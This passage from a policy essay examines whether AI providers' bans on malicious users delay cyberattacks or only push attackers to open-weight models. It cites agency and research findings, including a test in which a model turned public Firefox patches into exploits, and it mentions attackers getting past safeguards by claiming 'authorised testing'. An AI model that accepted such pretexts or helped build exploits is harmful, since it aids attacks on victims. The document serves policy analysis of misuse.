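None of these sources tracks where banned users went. In the best-documented cases, such as those of the Tumbler Ridge shooter and the operator of the virus researchers' platform, people came back to the same provider. That doesn't mean returning is more common than leaving, because a provider may recognise someone who returns but can't see where someone who left has gone. Exposed servers like the ones CrowdStrike examined could provide a better test. If they recorded when each model was used, and the provider shared the dates of its bans, investigators could check whether a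 group's use of DeepSeek jumped just after it lost access to Claude.

### Buying time or losing sight

The case for restriction is strongest for attacks that need the newest models. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The maker of a web browser, for example, could use those months to find and fix flaws for all its users at once. The model's developer could also use that time to learn what misuse of the new abilities looks like and tell others what to watch for.

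How useful the time is depends on who uses it. The NCSC says that ordinary good practice, which it has repeatedly advised, would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Organisations that still haven't followed that advice may not do much with another four months. Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 took Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

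On a more pessimistic reading, restriction mainly removes the cases a provider can see. Lawfare argued in June 2026 that open models were already "extremely useful" for coordinating hacking tasks, although the open model it discussed was worse than closed models at finding and exploiting flaws. If older abilities are enough for an attack, stricter rules on the newest model won't delay it.

Provider data alone can't show whether safeguards stopped attackers or attackers moved to another supplier. Fable and Mythos are nearly absent from the misuse cases that Anthropic published in September, and either explanation would fit. Counts from victims would help. If a provider's detections halved while victims reported as many AI-assisted attacks as before, it would be more likely that attackers had moved. The NCSC's account provides some of the data from victims, but there is no matching series from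 providers.

Both readings are probably right about different harms. The months of delay matter for attacks that only the best models can carry out, but matter little for routine break-ins. It is too early to be reassured by attackers' continued use of hosted models, because they might move to open models once a provider closes off the "authorised testing" excuse. It would still be right to close it off, because some attackers would fail or give up. But a provider that expects a banned group to move to an open model has a reason to collect what it can before the ban, such as the group's targets and server addresses, so that victims and other companies can recognise the group later. Anthropic did some of this while mapping the 2025 espionage campaign. Leaving an account open longer to learn more would be hard to defend if its owner were breaking into hospitals in the meantime.
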